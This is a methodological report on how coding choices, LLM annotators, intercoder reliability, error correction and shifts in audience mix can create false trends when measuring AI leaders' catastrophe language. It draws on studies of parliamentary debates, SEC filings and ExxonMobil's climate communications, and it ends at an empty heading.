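Talk about jobs changed differently from other talk about AI in 2026. In 2025, Amodei had warned that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The retreat from such warnings had begun by 26 May 2026, when *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that both men had joined it. Their companies backed the petition for slower development several weeks later.

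Altman said outright that he had been wrong, but Amodei's change is harder to classify. Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* reports that he too admitted error, but it attributes to him the argument that when AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands and makes the worker more productive. That forecast about how jobs will change still allows for many job losses along the way. In his September essay, he again listed "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks.

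One day after Rogelberg's article described the chief executives as converging, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported nearly the opposite, describing the two companies as "warring camps". Its evidence from Anthropic was a speech at the Vatican in which Chris Olah, one of Amodei's co-founders, repeated the company's warnings. Quotations supported both accounts, partly because the articles quoted different people.

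Jobs need a separate code for this reason. If a codebook puts unemployment and loss of control into one "risk" category, the softer talk in May and the sharper talk in September partly cancel out, and the year seems to show little change. The Future of Life Institute has this problem, because it lists Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs as an example of communicating extreme risks.

### Where the series stops

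On 24 August 2026, Altman told a podcast that the industry had dwelt too much on risks and neglected the benefits. Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, also has him arguing that doomsday had not happened and that forecasters should take this into account. On 12 September, he agreed that AI development needed pacing. A history of his language would therefore end with him either tired of alarm or calling for restraint, depending on which of these dates it stopped at.

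Anthropic changed its position almost as fast. In mid-August, when OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down (Axios, 2026). Within a month, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the whole industry must slow down.

The last point in a short series can change the whole trend. Suppose a leader's catastrophe language falls from 5 mentions per 1,000 words in 2021 to 4, 3, 2 and then 1 in 2025. The best-fitting straight line drops by one mention a year. If the rate then jumps to 7 in 2026, the best-fitting line through all six years is flat. Neither line describes a long decline followed by a sudden rise well.

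The years a study covers also affect the trend it finds. A series that begins in 2023 starts with the statement on extinction and, by Amodei's account, near the height of doom talk, so risk language was likely to decline at first whatever leaders believed. The essays Pérez-Urbina studied and the OpenAI publications Wilfley and colleagues studied both stop in 2025, so neither study could detect the return of alarm in 2026.

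Extending those studies to September 2026 would create the opposite problem, because they would end just after a frightening accident and just before an election. A researcher can check for this by recalculating the trend with several start and end dates. If the trend reverses without the final three months, it mostly reflects those months.

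## How do coding choices shape the trend?

Researchers usually code leaders' language with a word list, human readers or a language model. Each method misses some passages and wrongly flags others. If those mistakes are more common in some years, the count can rise or fall even when the leaders' language stays the same.

### Word lists, human coders and language models

Word lists are the simplest method. The researcher chooses terms such as "extinction" and "existential risk", and software flags every passage that contains one. Anyone who reruns the list on the same text gets the same count. But a list finds only the wording the researcher thought to include, so this example would miss a sentence about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet, the danger Amodei described in September 2026.

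Human coders can recognise that sentence as a warning even if swarms are not in the codebook. But human coders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with each other.

A language model can process ten years of interviews in an afternoon and recognise warnings phrased in unfamiliar words. The researcher still has to choose the model, its settings, the wording of the prompt and a way to turn each reply into a category. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of current practice, found that social scientists make these choices in very different ways and report them inconsistently.

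Worries about automatic coding predate these models. In *Text as Data*, a guide for political scientists, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) welcomed automated methods because they make large collections of text affordable to study, but warned that they are "no substitute for careful thought". They also wanted researchers to validate a method again for each new problem, since a word list that works well on newspapers may work badly on Senate testimony.

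### One passage under five rules

Consider an invented passage in which a leader names a risk and then promises a technical fix:

> A system much smarter than us could slip out of our control. That would be a disaster for everyone. I'm confident that better alignment research will prevent it.

| Rule | Label | Catastrophe count |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords: "extinction", "existential", "loss of control" | None | 0 |
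| One code per sentence | Catastrophe, catastrophe, safety | 2 |
| Whole paragraph, several codes allowed | Catastrophe and safety | 1 |
| Whole paragraph, main point only | Safety | 0 |
| Severity from 0 (no harm) to 3 (extinction or loss of control) | 3 for the harm he describes, perhaps 1 for the harm he expects | A score instead of a count |

The keyword rule fails because the leader says "slip out of our control" instead of "loss of control". Adding "control" to the list would catch this phrase, but it would also flag every mention of export controls.

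Under the sentence rule, a coder who sees sentences one at a time might leave out "That would be a disaster for everyone," because only the sentence before it shows that it is about AI. The severity scale needs an instruction for how to score a terrible outcome that the leader describes but says he doesn't expect.

Suppose he repeats the warning ten years later in a single sentence: "A system much smarter than us could slip out of our control, which would be a disaster for everyone, but I'm confident that better alignment research will prevent it." If a sentence can have more than one code, the number of catastrophe sentences falls from two to one, while their share of all sentences rises from two-thirds to 100%. The number of catastrophe paragraphs stays at one. In interviews, the transcriber decides where most sentences end, so a new transcriber could cause the same changes.

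The main-point rule is especially risky for this subject because the executives and investors Pérez-Urbina studied nearly always followed a warning with reassurance. If leaders had at first only warned of catastrophe and later learned to add a remedy, main-point coding would show safety language replacing catastrophe language. A rule that allows several codes would more accurately show steady catastrophe language and more safety language.

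### Denials and other people's words

In November 2023 Altman said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." A keyword list that includes "extinct" would count this as catastrophe language, and so would a human coder whose codebook asks only whether a passage mentions catastrophe. If leaders spent more time rebutting predictions of doom, the count would rise even as they became more dismissive.

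A codebook can avoid this by recording both the subject and whether the speaker asserts the danger, denies it, or reports someone else's view. Language models are poor at recognizing reported views.

The best evidence comes from a study of a different political subject. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label about 63,000 sentences on migrants, from 1867 to 2025, as expressing solidarity, anti-solidarity, both ("mixed") or neither ("none"). The researchers compared a sample of the models' labels with labels from trained student assistants.

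Some of the models attributed hostile views to speakers who were quoting those views to criticise them. In the hand-coded sample from 2015 onwards, this mistake accounted for 7.9% of the 479 anti-solidarity labels that three of the models assigned. Largely because of it, two of the models overstated anti-solidarity, most clearly among speakers from the Greens and the Left Party. The same mistake could make an AI leader who often quotes doomsayers to dismiss them look as alarmed as one who agrees with them.

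### Risk and benefit: one scale or two?

Some codebooks put fear and hope at opposite ends of one scale, such as Fast and Horvitz's, which ran from pessimistic to optimistic. Pérez-Urbina's adherence score also combines opposing kinds of language into a single number, regardless of how they are weighted.

A single scale from risk to benefit can't distinguish a leader who talks a great deal about both from one who talks about neither. Suppose a leader makes 1 warning and 1 promise per 1,000 words in 2015, and 5 of each in 2025. The difference is zero in both years, so a chart of it would be flat even though both rates had increased fivefold. Amodei's September 2026 essay, which discusses both cures and disaster, would land near the middle of such a scale.

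Adding a "mixed" category helps only if coders use it. When Kostikova and colleagues compared each human annotator with the consensus of the others, the annotator chose "mixed" for 42% of the passages that the consensus had labeled that way. GPT-5 chose it for 27% of "mixed" passages and the open model gpt-oss-120B for 24%, but Llama-3.3-70B, another open model, chose it for 47%. The models that did worse often assigned these passages to one side.

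It is safer to record separately whether the speaker in each passage describes a catastrophe and whether they promise a large benefit. Researchers who want a single score can subtract one rate from the other later, but they can't recover the two rates if they have only the difference.

### Why 94% agreement can be poor

When catastrophe language is rare, a high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about which passages contain it. Suppose two people independently code 100 passages. Both mark 4 as catastrophe language, only one of them marks another 6, and neither marks the remaining 90. They agree on 94% of passages, but 90 of those 94 agreements are on passages with no catastrophe language. Of the 10 passages that at least one of them marked, they agree on only 4.

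The standard remedy is a measure of intercoder reliability that allows for chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines his version as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. For the two coders above, the calculation goes like this:

1. They disagree on 6 of 100 passages, so observed disagreement is 0.06.
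2. Together they made 200 marks. Of these, 14 are "catastrophe" (two for each of the 4 shared passages and one for each of the 6 splits), and 186 are "other".
3. Two marks drawn at random from the 200 would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 186 ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.131. This is the expected disagreement.
4. Alpha is 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.131, or about 0.54.

Content analysts conventionally look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and accept values down to about 0.67 for tentative conclusions, but these coders' alpha is well below both thresholds.

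Raw agreement is less informative when a category is rare. Artstein gives the example of a text of over 19,000 words and symbols, about 200 of which belong to the category of interest. Two annotators who each picked 200 with no overlap would still agree on 98% of the text, but their alpha would be very slightly below zero. Explicit talk of extinction may be about as rare in a leader's business interviews, so percentage agreement alone is very little evidence that coders can reliably identify it.

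Severity scales need a version of alpha that treats a disagreement between 2 and 3 as smaller than one between 0 and 3. The choice of version can decide whether a study meets its reliability threshold. In one of Krippendorff's examples, with four coders and 12 items, alpha is 0.74 if every disagreement counts equally and 0.85 if larger gaps count for more.

A study of change also needs a separate measure of agreement for each period. Kostikova and colleagues used a related measure, Cohen's kappa, and found agreement of 0.62 in their first batch of passages but 0.47 in a second batch that added older ones. A single figure for all the years would have hidden the difficulty of the older texts.

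A high alpha shows only that coders agree. If two coders learned the same outdated list of warning phrases, both will miss newer ones, and alpha can still be high.

### How coding errors create a trend

Suppose that 20% of a leader's passages contain catastrophe language, both early and late in the decade. In both periods, a coder correctly excludes 95% of the passages without such language. The coder finds 90% of the passages that contain it in the early period but only 60% in the later one, because the vocabulary has changed.

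| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 20% | 20% |
| True cases found | 90% of 20% = 18% | 60% of 20% = 12% |
| False alarms | 5% of 80% = 4% | 5% of 80% = 4% |
| **Measured share** | **22%** | **16%** |

The measured share falls by more than a quarter even though the leader's language about danger is exactly as common as before. The coder's overall accuracy, 94% in the early period and 88% in the later one, wouldn't raise much suspicion.

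If a researcher knows the error rates, a simple formula removes the false trend:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of true cases the coder finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of other passages the coder wrongly flags. The formula gives (0.22 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20 for the early period and (0.16 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20 for the later one. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses to estimate how much online content breaks a platform's rules.

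The researcher has to measure the error rates separately in each period. If she checked the coder only once, on a sample from the whole decade, she might find an average sensitivity of 75%. The formula would then give about 24% for the early period and 16% for the later one. The false decline would grow from 6 points to almost 9, while she believed the correction had removed it.

The error rates are themselves estimates. A random sample of 100 passages from the later period would contain only about 20 true cases. A sensitivity estimate based on 20 cases could easily be off by 11 points in either direction, which would put the corrected share between 17% and 25%.

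False positives are a bigger problem when the category is rare. If only 1% of passages contained catastrophe language, a coder with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate would flag nearly 6% of all passages, and about 85% of those flags would be wrong. A researcher has to check many passages without catastrophe language to estimate a small false-positive rate precisely.

In the German debates, the errors went in the opposite direction from this invented case. The models did worse on old texts and too often labelled speeches from 1867 to 1900 as "none", perhaps partly because speakers then expressed solidarity through legal argument instead of open emotion. Uncorrected counts would therefore tend to exaggerate any rise in solidarity or anti-solidarity since then. A model trained mostly on recent text might also do worse on the vocabulary of 2015 than on that of 2025, though ten years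 is a much smaller gap.

Linguists often check errors by date and genre. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of the English verb "consider", found only 14 errors in 1,454 lines on one task, but still broke them down by decade and type of text. Error rates ranged from zero in television and film to 1.5% in academic writing. A study of AI leaders could do the same for essays, interviews and hearings, though its error rates would probably be much higher because the category is harder to code.

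### How far the choice of model changes the answer

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often coding by language models leads to the wrong conclusion. They had 18 models produce 13 million labels for texts from 37 coding tasks in published social science, using at least five prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, first with human labels and then with each set of model labels.

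A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction. Conclusions were wrong about 31% of the time with the best models and about 50% with the smallest, compared with about 62% for conclusions drawn at random. Missed differences were more common than false ones, so a researcher should worry about missing a real change in leaders' language as well as about finding a false one.

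The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models when judging ideology or how a text frames an issue. Deciding whether a leader is warning about AI or promoting it is probably closer to judging ideology or framing.

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a false conclusion through the choice of model, prompt or settings. It can happen by accident, but is also easy to do on purpose. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%. A researcher who wanted to show that Altman had grown less worried could keep trying combinations until one gave that result, and readers who saw only the final set-up could not tell.

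These figures need adjusting before anyone applies them to a study today. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now far behind the best. The test also counts a conclusion as wrong when a tiny change in the labels moves a borderline result across the threshold for significance. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, and texts of that kind are the most likely to cause coding errors in a study of leaders' speech.

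Better models don't fully solve the problem, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulate 10,000 medical records and a drug whose true effect on side effects is 1.0 on their scale. One simulated coder is right 85% of the time and makes mistakes at random, which shrinks the estimated effect to 0.62. Two others are right about 94% of the time. One mostly misses side effects in patients who took the drug, which gives an estimate of 0.37, and the other mostly misses them in patients who didn't, which gives 1.43. A coder that misses more in early statements than in late ones, or the reverse, would distort a trend in the same way.

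Yang and Wang also re-ran two published studies with real models. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 pupils, human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44 on pupils' writing. When eight language models graded the same essays, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model. In a study of Russian state television, results from some models matched the original finding that officials were more likely to get credit for good economic news, while results from others suggested that officials were more likely to get blame for bad news.

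The wording of a prompt can affect results as much as the choice of model. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) used a Mistral model to label texts by their stance on abortion. The model classified 37.1% as against when the prompt emphasised safety and 53.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Both figures understated opposition, which was actually 67.5%. Models in the study sometimes chose neutral labels over strong ones. The same tendency in coding AI leaders' statements would make both frightened and euphoric leaders look calmer than they were.

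A change of prompt can shift one result by 17 points even if no style of prompt is reliably better. Such a shift is therefore consistent with Baumann and colleagues' finding that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain. They were testing whether detailed prompts, or prompts with examples, reliably reduce wrong conclusions across many tasks.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes a check based on intercoder reliability. The researcher gives a model several prompts that mean the same thing and measures how often its labels match. Low agreement is a clear warning that the labels may be unreliable, but high agreement is less informative because a model can make the same mistake under every wording.

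*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that companies can change the models they offer online without telling users. If a researcher codes the 2025 interviews in 2025 and the 2026 interviews a year later, a change in the model could look like a change in the leaders' language. Running one fixed model over the whole corpus at once avoids this problem, and a downloaded open model can't change without the researcher noticing.

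### Correcting the count with a hand-coded sample

Comparing several models shows that they disagree, but not which one is right. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, found that estimates in finance and political economy changed in size, direction and significance depending on the model and prompt. They conclude that researchers have to collect a sample of trusted labels, usually by careful human reading.

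Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, show how to use such a sample. In their simulation, even labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their method, design-based supervised learning, keeps the machine's label for every passage and adds a correction for those that a person has also coded:

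corrected value = machine label + (human label − machine label) ÷ probability of selection for hand-coding

The full method replaces the raw machine label with a prediction of the human label, based on the machine label and other facts about the text. A simpler version shows why it works. Of 1,000 passages from the later period in the example above, the coder flags 160, including 120 true cases and 40 false alarms. It misses another 80 true cases. A researcher hand-codes a random 100 passages and, on average, finds 8 missed cases and 4 false alarms. Each represents ten passages because the chance of selection was one in ten. The correction therefore adds 80 and subtracts 40, which brings the total to 200, or 20%.

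This works without a separate estimate of sensitivity, and it remains valid even if the machine's labels are very biased. However, every passage must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the researcher can't just use quotations that seemed interesting.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. On one about misinformation, the model's labels were 78% accurate, and the rate of misinformation estimated from them was off by 9 percentage points. With 100 hand-coded texts, the method removed almost all of that bias. But estimates from the hand-coded texts alone didn't have that bias either, and adding the machine labels reduced the typical error only from 5.0 points to 4.3. For a corpus of a few thousand passages by a handful of AI leaders, it may be better to spend the money on hand-coding more passages.

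Kostikova and colleagues applied the method to change over time. They drew their hand-coded passages from every decade, then tested the correction by hiding about 80% of the human labels. The correction cut the typical error in each label's share per decade from 7.7 percentage points to 4.2. That is a large improvement, but a change of three or four points would still be hard to detect.

Baumann and colleagues found that correction brought false discoveries down to the expected level but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. If the correction is based on a small sample, a flat trend may mean only that the sample was too small to show a decline.

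### Hiding the speaker and the date

The correction relies on the human labels being right, but coders have opinions about AI leaders. Someone who believes that Altman became more commercial after 2022 may read an ambiguous sentence from 2015 as sincere alarm and a similar one from 2025 as public relations. The coding would then confirm the trend the coder expected. Pérez-Urbina had no protection against this bias because he had selected the texts himself and knew who wrote them and when.

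The usual protection is to remove names and dates and shuffle the passages. Shuffling also prevents a false decline in catastrophe language, which would appear if coders worked through the decade in order and became stricter as they tired. Kostikova and colleagues removed the speaker and party from the text they gave the models but kept three sentences on either side of each passage. Context like this helps coders spot quotations and jokes, such as Altman's joke about the end of the world.

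Hiding the source doesn't always work. A mention of GPT-4 reveals the rough date, and many coders would recognise a famous line from Altman's 2015 blog post. A language model's training data may include that line many times. Ludwig and colleagues found signs that models had been trained on datasets that economists use. They treat this mainly as a problem for forecasting, but it could also affect coding, because a model that recognises a speech might draw on what commentators have written about the speaker.

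Researchers can test for this by asking human or machine coders to guess the speaker and year after labelling each passage. They can also give different coders the same sentence attributed to different speakers. If a warning gets a higher severity score under Musk's name than under Zuckerberg's, the speaker's identity is influencing the scores.

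## How much of a trend can come from a change of audience?

Even if every statement is coded correctly, a leader's move from Senate hearings to business podcasts can create a false trend. A simple formula shows how large it can be.

The overall rate is a weighted average. For each venue, a researcher multiplies its share of the passages by the rate of catastrophe language there, then adds up the results:

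overall rate = (share of venue 1 × rate in venue 1) + (share of venue 2 × rate in venue 2) + …

Suppose a leader speaks only at policy events and in business interviews. Catastrophe language appears in 40% of his passages from policy events and 5% of those from business interviews. Policy events make up 60% of the corpus early in the decade and 20% later.

| | Early | Later, same speech | Later, milder at policy events |
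|---|---|---|---|
| Policy events: share of corpus | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Policy events: catastrophe rate | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Business interviews: share of corpus | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Business interviews: catastrophe rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Overall rate** | **26%** | **12%** | **10%** |

In the middle column, a composition effect has cut the overall rate by more than half, although the leader speaks exactly as before in both venues.

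A change in the mix of audiences can even hide a rise. If his rate had risen to 50% at policy events and 8% in business interviews, the overall rate would still have fallen, from 26% to about 16%.

### Splitting the drop in two

In the last column of the table, the leader also becomes milder at policy events, and the overall rate drops by 16 points. The mix's share of that drop depends on which change the researcher makes first. Changing the mix first takes the rate from 26% to 12%, so the mix accounts for 14 points and his speech for 2. Changing his speech first takes the rate from 26% to 20%, so speech accounts for 6 points and the mix for 10.

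Neither order is more correct than the other. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the usual solution in 1955, which is to take the average of the two. For each venue:

mix effect = change in share × average of the two rates

speech effect = change in rate × average of the two shares

For this leader, the calculation goes like this:

1. Policy events lose 40 points of share, and their average rate is 35%. That lowers the overall rate by 14 points.
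2. Business interviews gain 40 points of share at a rate of 5%, which adds back 2 points. The total mix effect is a fall of 12 points.
3. The rate at policy events falls by 10 points, and their average share is 40%. The speech effect is therefore a fall of 4 points, since nothing changed in the business interviews.

Three-quarters of the apparent decline comes from the mix.

Those 12 points matter because they may reflect the leader's own choices. A leader chooses many of his venues, and if he turns down policy panels to appear on business podcasts, he changes what the public hears from him, perhaps on purpose. But the mix of venues can also change because different people invite him, or because the researcher found more transcripts of one kind. Kitagawa's method separates the two parts of the drop but doesn't explain why either occurred.

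A three-hour podcast may contain more passages than a dozen short speeches, so a single long interview can shift the mix of audiences for a whole year.

### Holding the venues fixed

One remedy is to apply the same venue weights to every year. With policy events and business interviews weighted equally, the leader's rate falls from 22.5% to 17.5%, and that drop reflects only the change in how he speaks.

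The fall is 6 points when weighted by the early mix and 2 points when weighted by the later mix. The choice of weights can also reverse the direction of the trend. Suppose his rate fell by 10 points at policy events but rose by 5 in business interviews. The overall rate would then fall by 4 points with the early mix and rise by 2 with the later mix. Researchers should therefore publish the rate for each venue as well as the total. Weights based on audience size make sense if the question is what the public hears. Equal weights are better for describing how a leader talks across settings.

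A simpler option is to compare statements within one venue. The leader's rate at policy events fell from 40% to 30%, and a change in the number of business interviews can't affect that comparison. But a venue can change while keeping its name. Altman's two Senate hearings, for instance, had nearly opposite purposes. A researcher could put hearings about new rules and hearings about American competitiveness in separate categories, but each split leaves fewer passages per category.

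Some categories will eventually be empty. If a leader attended no policy events in a given year, his rate there is unknown, not zero. Entering zero in the equal-weights calculation would give an overall rate of 2.5% and a large false decline. Dropping policy events for that year alone would give 5%, which is almost as misleading.

A better way to handle the gap is to compare only venues that have data in both periods, or to combine several years into one period. The researcher can also calculate a range. If the missing rate was probably between 30% and 40%, the overall rate was probably between 17.5% and 22.5%. If she has no basis for such a guess, the range is 2.5% to 52.5%, and she should say that she can learn very little from that year. She shouldn't copy the rate from the year before, because that assumes the leader's speech was stable, which is what she is trying to find out.

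The rate for a venue with few passages needs similar caution. If a venue has only ten passages, recoding one changes its rate by 10 percentage points and the equally weighted total by 5.

### When the speakers change

The same formula applies when the mix of leaders changes. Suppose one leader uses catastrophe language in 30% of his passages and another in 10%, and neither rate changes. If the first leader supplies three-quarters of the corpus early on and one-quarter later, the overall rate falls from 25% to 15%.

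A rule such as "include the heads of the leading AI companies" will likely change which leaders are in the corpus over time, because companies rise, fall and replace their chief executives. Amodei would enter the corpus only after he co-founded Anthropic in 2021, though he had written about AI safety for years. The researcher can follow a fixed group of leaders throughout the period, give each of them equal weight, and report newcomers separately.

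Ideally she would do this for each leader in each venue, since one leader may mostly testify while another mostly gives interviews. But four leaders, three venues and ten years make 120 combinations, and many would have few passages or none. So a study of two or three leaders in one or two venues may be more reliable than one that covers everybody.

### Do audiences make enough difference to matter?

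The mix effect is proportional to the gap between venues. In the example above, a 40-point shift in share and an average gap of 30 points between the two rates produced an effect of 12 points. With a gap of 3 points, the same shift would have produced an effect of about 1 point, which is too small to matter.

Nobody appears to have measured this gap for AI leaders. *Method, Mind, and Morality* offers some indirect evidence, drawing on 57 interviews with AI professionals and millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts. It lists communicating across groups, such as colleagues, friends and family, as one of four main difficulties people have in making sense of AI. So people who work in AI find it hard to talk to different audiences, but this doesn't tell us how much they change what they say. Comparing the newspaper articles with the Twitter posts can't isolate the effect of audience either,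 because mostly different people write them.

Comparing OpenAI's research papers with its web articles has a similar problem, since they differ in length as well as readership. A better comparison would use two texts that the same organisation wrote in the same year for different purposes, and American companies produce such pairs every year.

### Two sections of the same annual filing

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual filings by over 7,000 US public companies. Companies submit these filings, known as 10-Ks, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The filings follow a standard format, with a Business section that describes what the company does and a Risk Factors section that must describe the most significant risks to the company or its shares. A company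 that omits something important or says something false may face SEC penalties, shareholder lawsuits or even criminal charges.

The search used a list of terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that were not about AI. They did not measure how many mentions the list missed.

| Reporting year | Companies that mention AI | AI sentences per filing, among those companies |
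|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13.0% | 5.0 |
| 2021 | 17.1% | 6.0 |
| 2022 | 18.9% | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 34.9% | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 50.6% | 9.3 |

Mentions of AI grew much faster in the Risk Factors section of the filings than in the Business section. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the Business section about doubled, from 12% in 2020 to nearly 25% in 2024. The share that mentioned it in Risk Factors rose more than tenfold, from 4% to 43%. The researchers report a sevenfold rise from 2022 on, which implies that the Risk Factors figure was about 6% that year and that most of the increase came afterward.

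In 2020, three times as many companies presented AI as part of their business as listed it among their risks. By 2024, far more companies listed it as a risk than presented it as part of their business. A researcher would have found steady commercial interest by reading only the Business sections, but a sharp rise in concern by reading only the Risk Factors sections.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that companies have become increasingly aware of the risks of AI. That is probably part of the explanation, since ChatGPT appeared near the end of 2022 and led even companies that don't use AI to think about it. In 2024, 26% of all companies mentioned AI under Risk Factors but not under Business. A bank, for example, might reasonably worry about AI-assisted fraud even if it sells nothing that uses AI.

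But legal pressure was growing at the same time. The SEC repeatedly warned companies against "AI-washing", or exaggerating their claims about AI, and penalised some for it. Shareholders sued others for not disclosing enough about AI risks. Earlier research found that companies wrote more about cybersecurity risks after the SEC issued new guidance. A company's lawyers could therefore have added a paragraph on AI even if its managers were no more worried than before. The filings don't show how much of the increase comes from each cause.

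Most of these passages are also not about catastrophe. The researchers read 444 sentences about AI risk from the 2024 filings of 50 companies, and the most common subjects were legal and competitive risks. Competitive risks can include adopting AI more slowly than rivals, which is a risk of using too little AI.

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout the period, so they filed no 10-Ks. If they go public, they will have to write Risk Factors sections. Adding those filings to a corpus of company statements would probably produce a sudden jump in risk language. The new venue would be a better explanation for that jump than a change in the companies' beliefs.

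### Does OpenAI contradict itself?

Some critics make the stronger accusation that OpenAI's messages to different audiences can't all be true. They say it tells recruits that it will probably build AI that transforms the world, governments that it takes safety extremely seriously, and investors that safety won't put it at a disadvantage against its competitors. In their account, OpenAI presents what it is building as powerful enough to dominate the world economy but not a threat to anyone.

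OpenAI has a reason to emphasise different things to each group. It is harder to establish whether it contradicts itself, because critics often paraphrase its messages in ways that can make compatible statements sound contradictory. The company may sincerely believe both that future systems could be extremely dangerous and that its current product is safe. It can also describe different parts of a complicated view to people who care about different things.

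A real contradiction requires conflicting answers to the same question, given to different audiences at about the same time. For example, OpenAI would be contradicting itself if it told investors that safety work would never delay a product and told senators that it expected such delays. A critic would need to quote both statements with their dates and show that they were typical. Two historians tried to do this for an oil company, and the dispute that followed shows how difficult it is.

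### ExxonMobil's research and its advertisements

In 2015, journalists used old internal documents to argue that ExxonMobil had long understood climate change while casting doubt on it in public. The company accused them of quoting selectively and told people to read the documents and decide for themselves. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, of Harvard's history of science department, set out to do that.

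Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, coded 187 documents of four types. The most public were "advertorials", paid advertisements written like editorials, on the opinion page of the New York Times. Supran and Oreskes recorded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and caused by humans, and whether it acknowledged or doubted that the effects were serious. They also recorded any doubt that the problem could be solved at a reasonable cost.

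| Type of document | Number | Acknowledge human-caused warming | Doubt it | Doubt that it is solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 32 | 80% | 5% at most | 9% |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 83% | 2% | 3% |
| Other publications | 47 | 66% | 17% | 19% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 12% | 81% | 64% |

The two columns on human-caused warming cover only documents that took a position on it, which were 63% to 74% of each type. The remaining documents with a position were mixed or expressed what the researchers considered reasonable doubt. The last column covers all documents.

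The contrast was weaker on whether climate change was serious. Of the 21 advertorials that took a position, 62% expressed doubt, but only ten of the peer-reviewed publications discussed the question. Among the internal documents that discussed it, the most common position mixed acknowledgement and doubt.

Supran and Oreskes allowed for "reasonable doubt" because they didn't want to blame the company for uncertainty that most scientists shared. They excused any doubt that warming was real up to 1990, and any doubt that humans were causing it up to 1995, the years in which, by their account, the United Nations' climate panel first reached each conclusion.

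Without this allowance, the share of internal documents that simply acknowledge human-caused warming drops from 80% to 17%, while 61% both acknowledge and doubt it. For example, a 1982 internal briefing estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1 °C, but also said there was no unambiguous evidence that warming had begun. Those two statements are consistent, so the allowance seems fair. The main contrast remains without it, since 14 of 18 internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming at least in part, compared with 5 of 26 advertorials.

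All but two of the internal documents came before the panel's 1990 report, while the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004, so the two sets differ in period as well as in audience. This difference strengthens the researchers' case, although it would usually be a serious flaw. The evidence for climate change grew stronger over those years, so the later documents should have expressed less doubt, but the advertorials expressed far more.

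### The critique that ExxonMobil paid for

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a content analysis specialist and communications professor at Cleveland State University, to evaluate the study, and submitted her report to a Texas court in March 2018. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she found seven fundamental flaws and concluded that the study lacked reliability, validity and objectivity.

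Her most important objection for comparing audiences was that the study grouped unlike documents together. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until they merged in 1999, but the study treated their statements as one speaker's. She also said the selection of documents was "not objective or consistent across document types" (*New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*, Washington Free Beacon).

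She was describing what this report, in discussing AI leaders, calls a composition effect. Most of the internal documents were Exxon's, while Mobil placed the advertorials that appeared before the merger, so part of the apparent difference between private and public language might have been a difference between the two companies.

She also objected that the investigators and a graduate student had done the coding knowing what the study was testing. Oreskes had written on Twitter in 2015 that of course Exxon had deliberately misled the public. Finally, Neuendorf argued that content analysis can't show how a statement affects the public, so the researchers had, as quoted by InsideSources, "improperly" inferred that the company misled people.

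In October 2020 an ExxonMobil vice president, Vijay Swarup, repeated the objection about two companies in the journal that had published the study. InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020) reports that he also criticised the choice of advertorials, which came from a collection compiled by the environmental group Greenpeace. (InsideClimate News had an interest in the dispute, since its own reporting had helped to start it.)

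### How the historians answered

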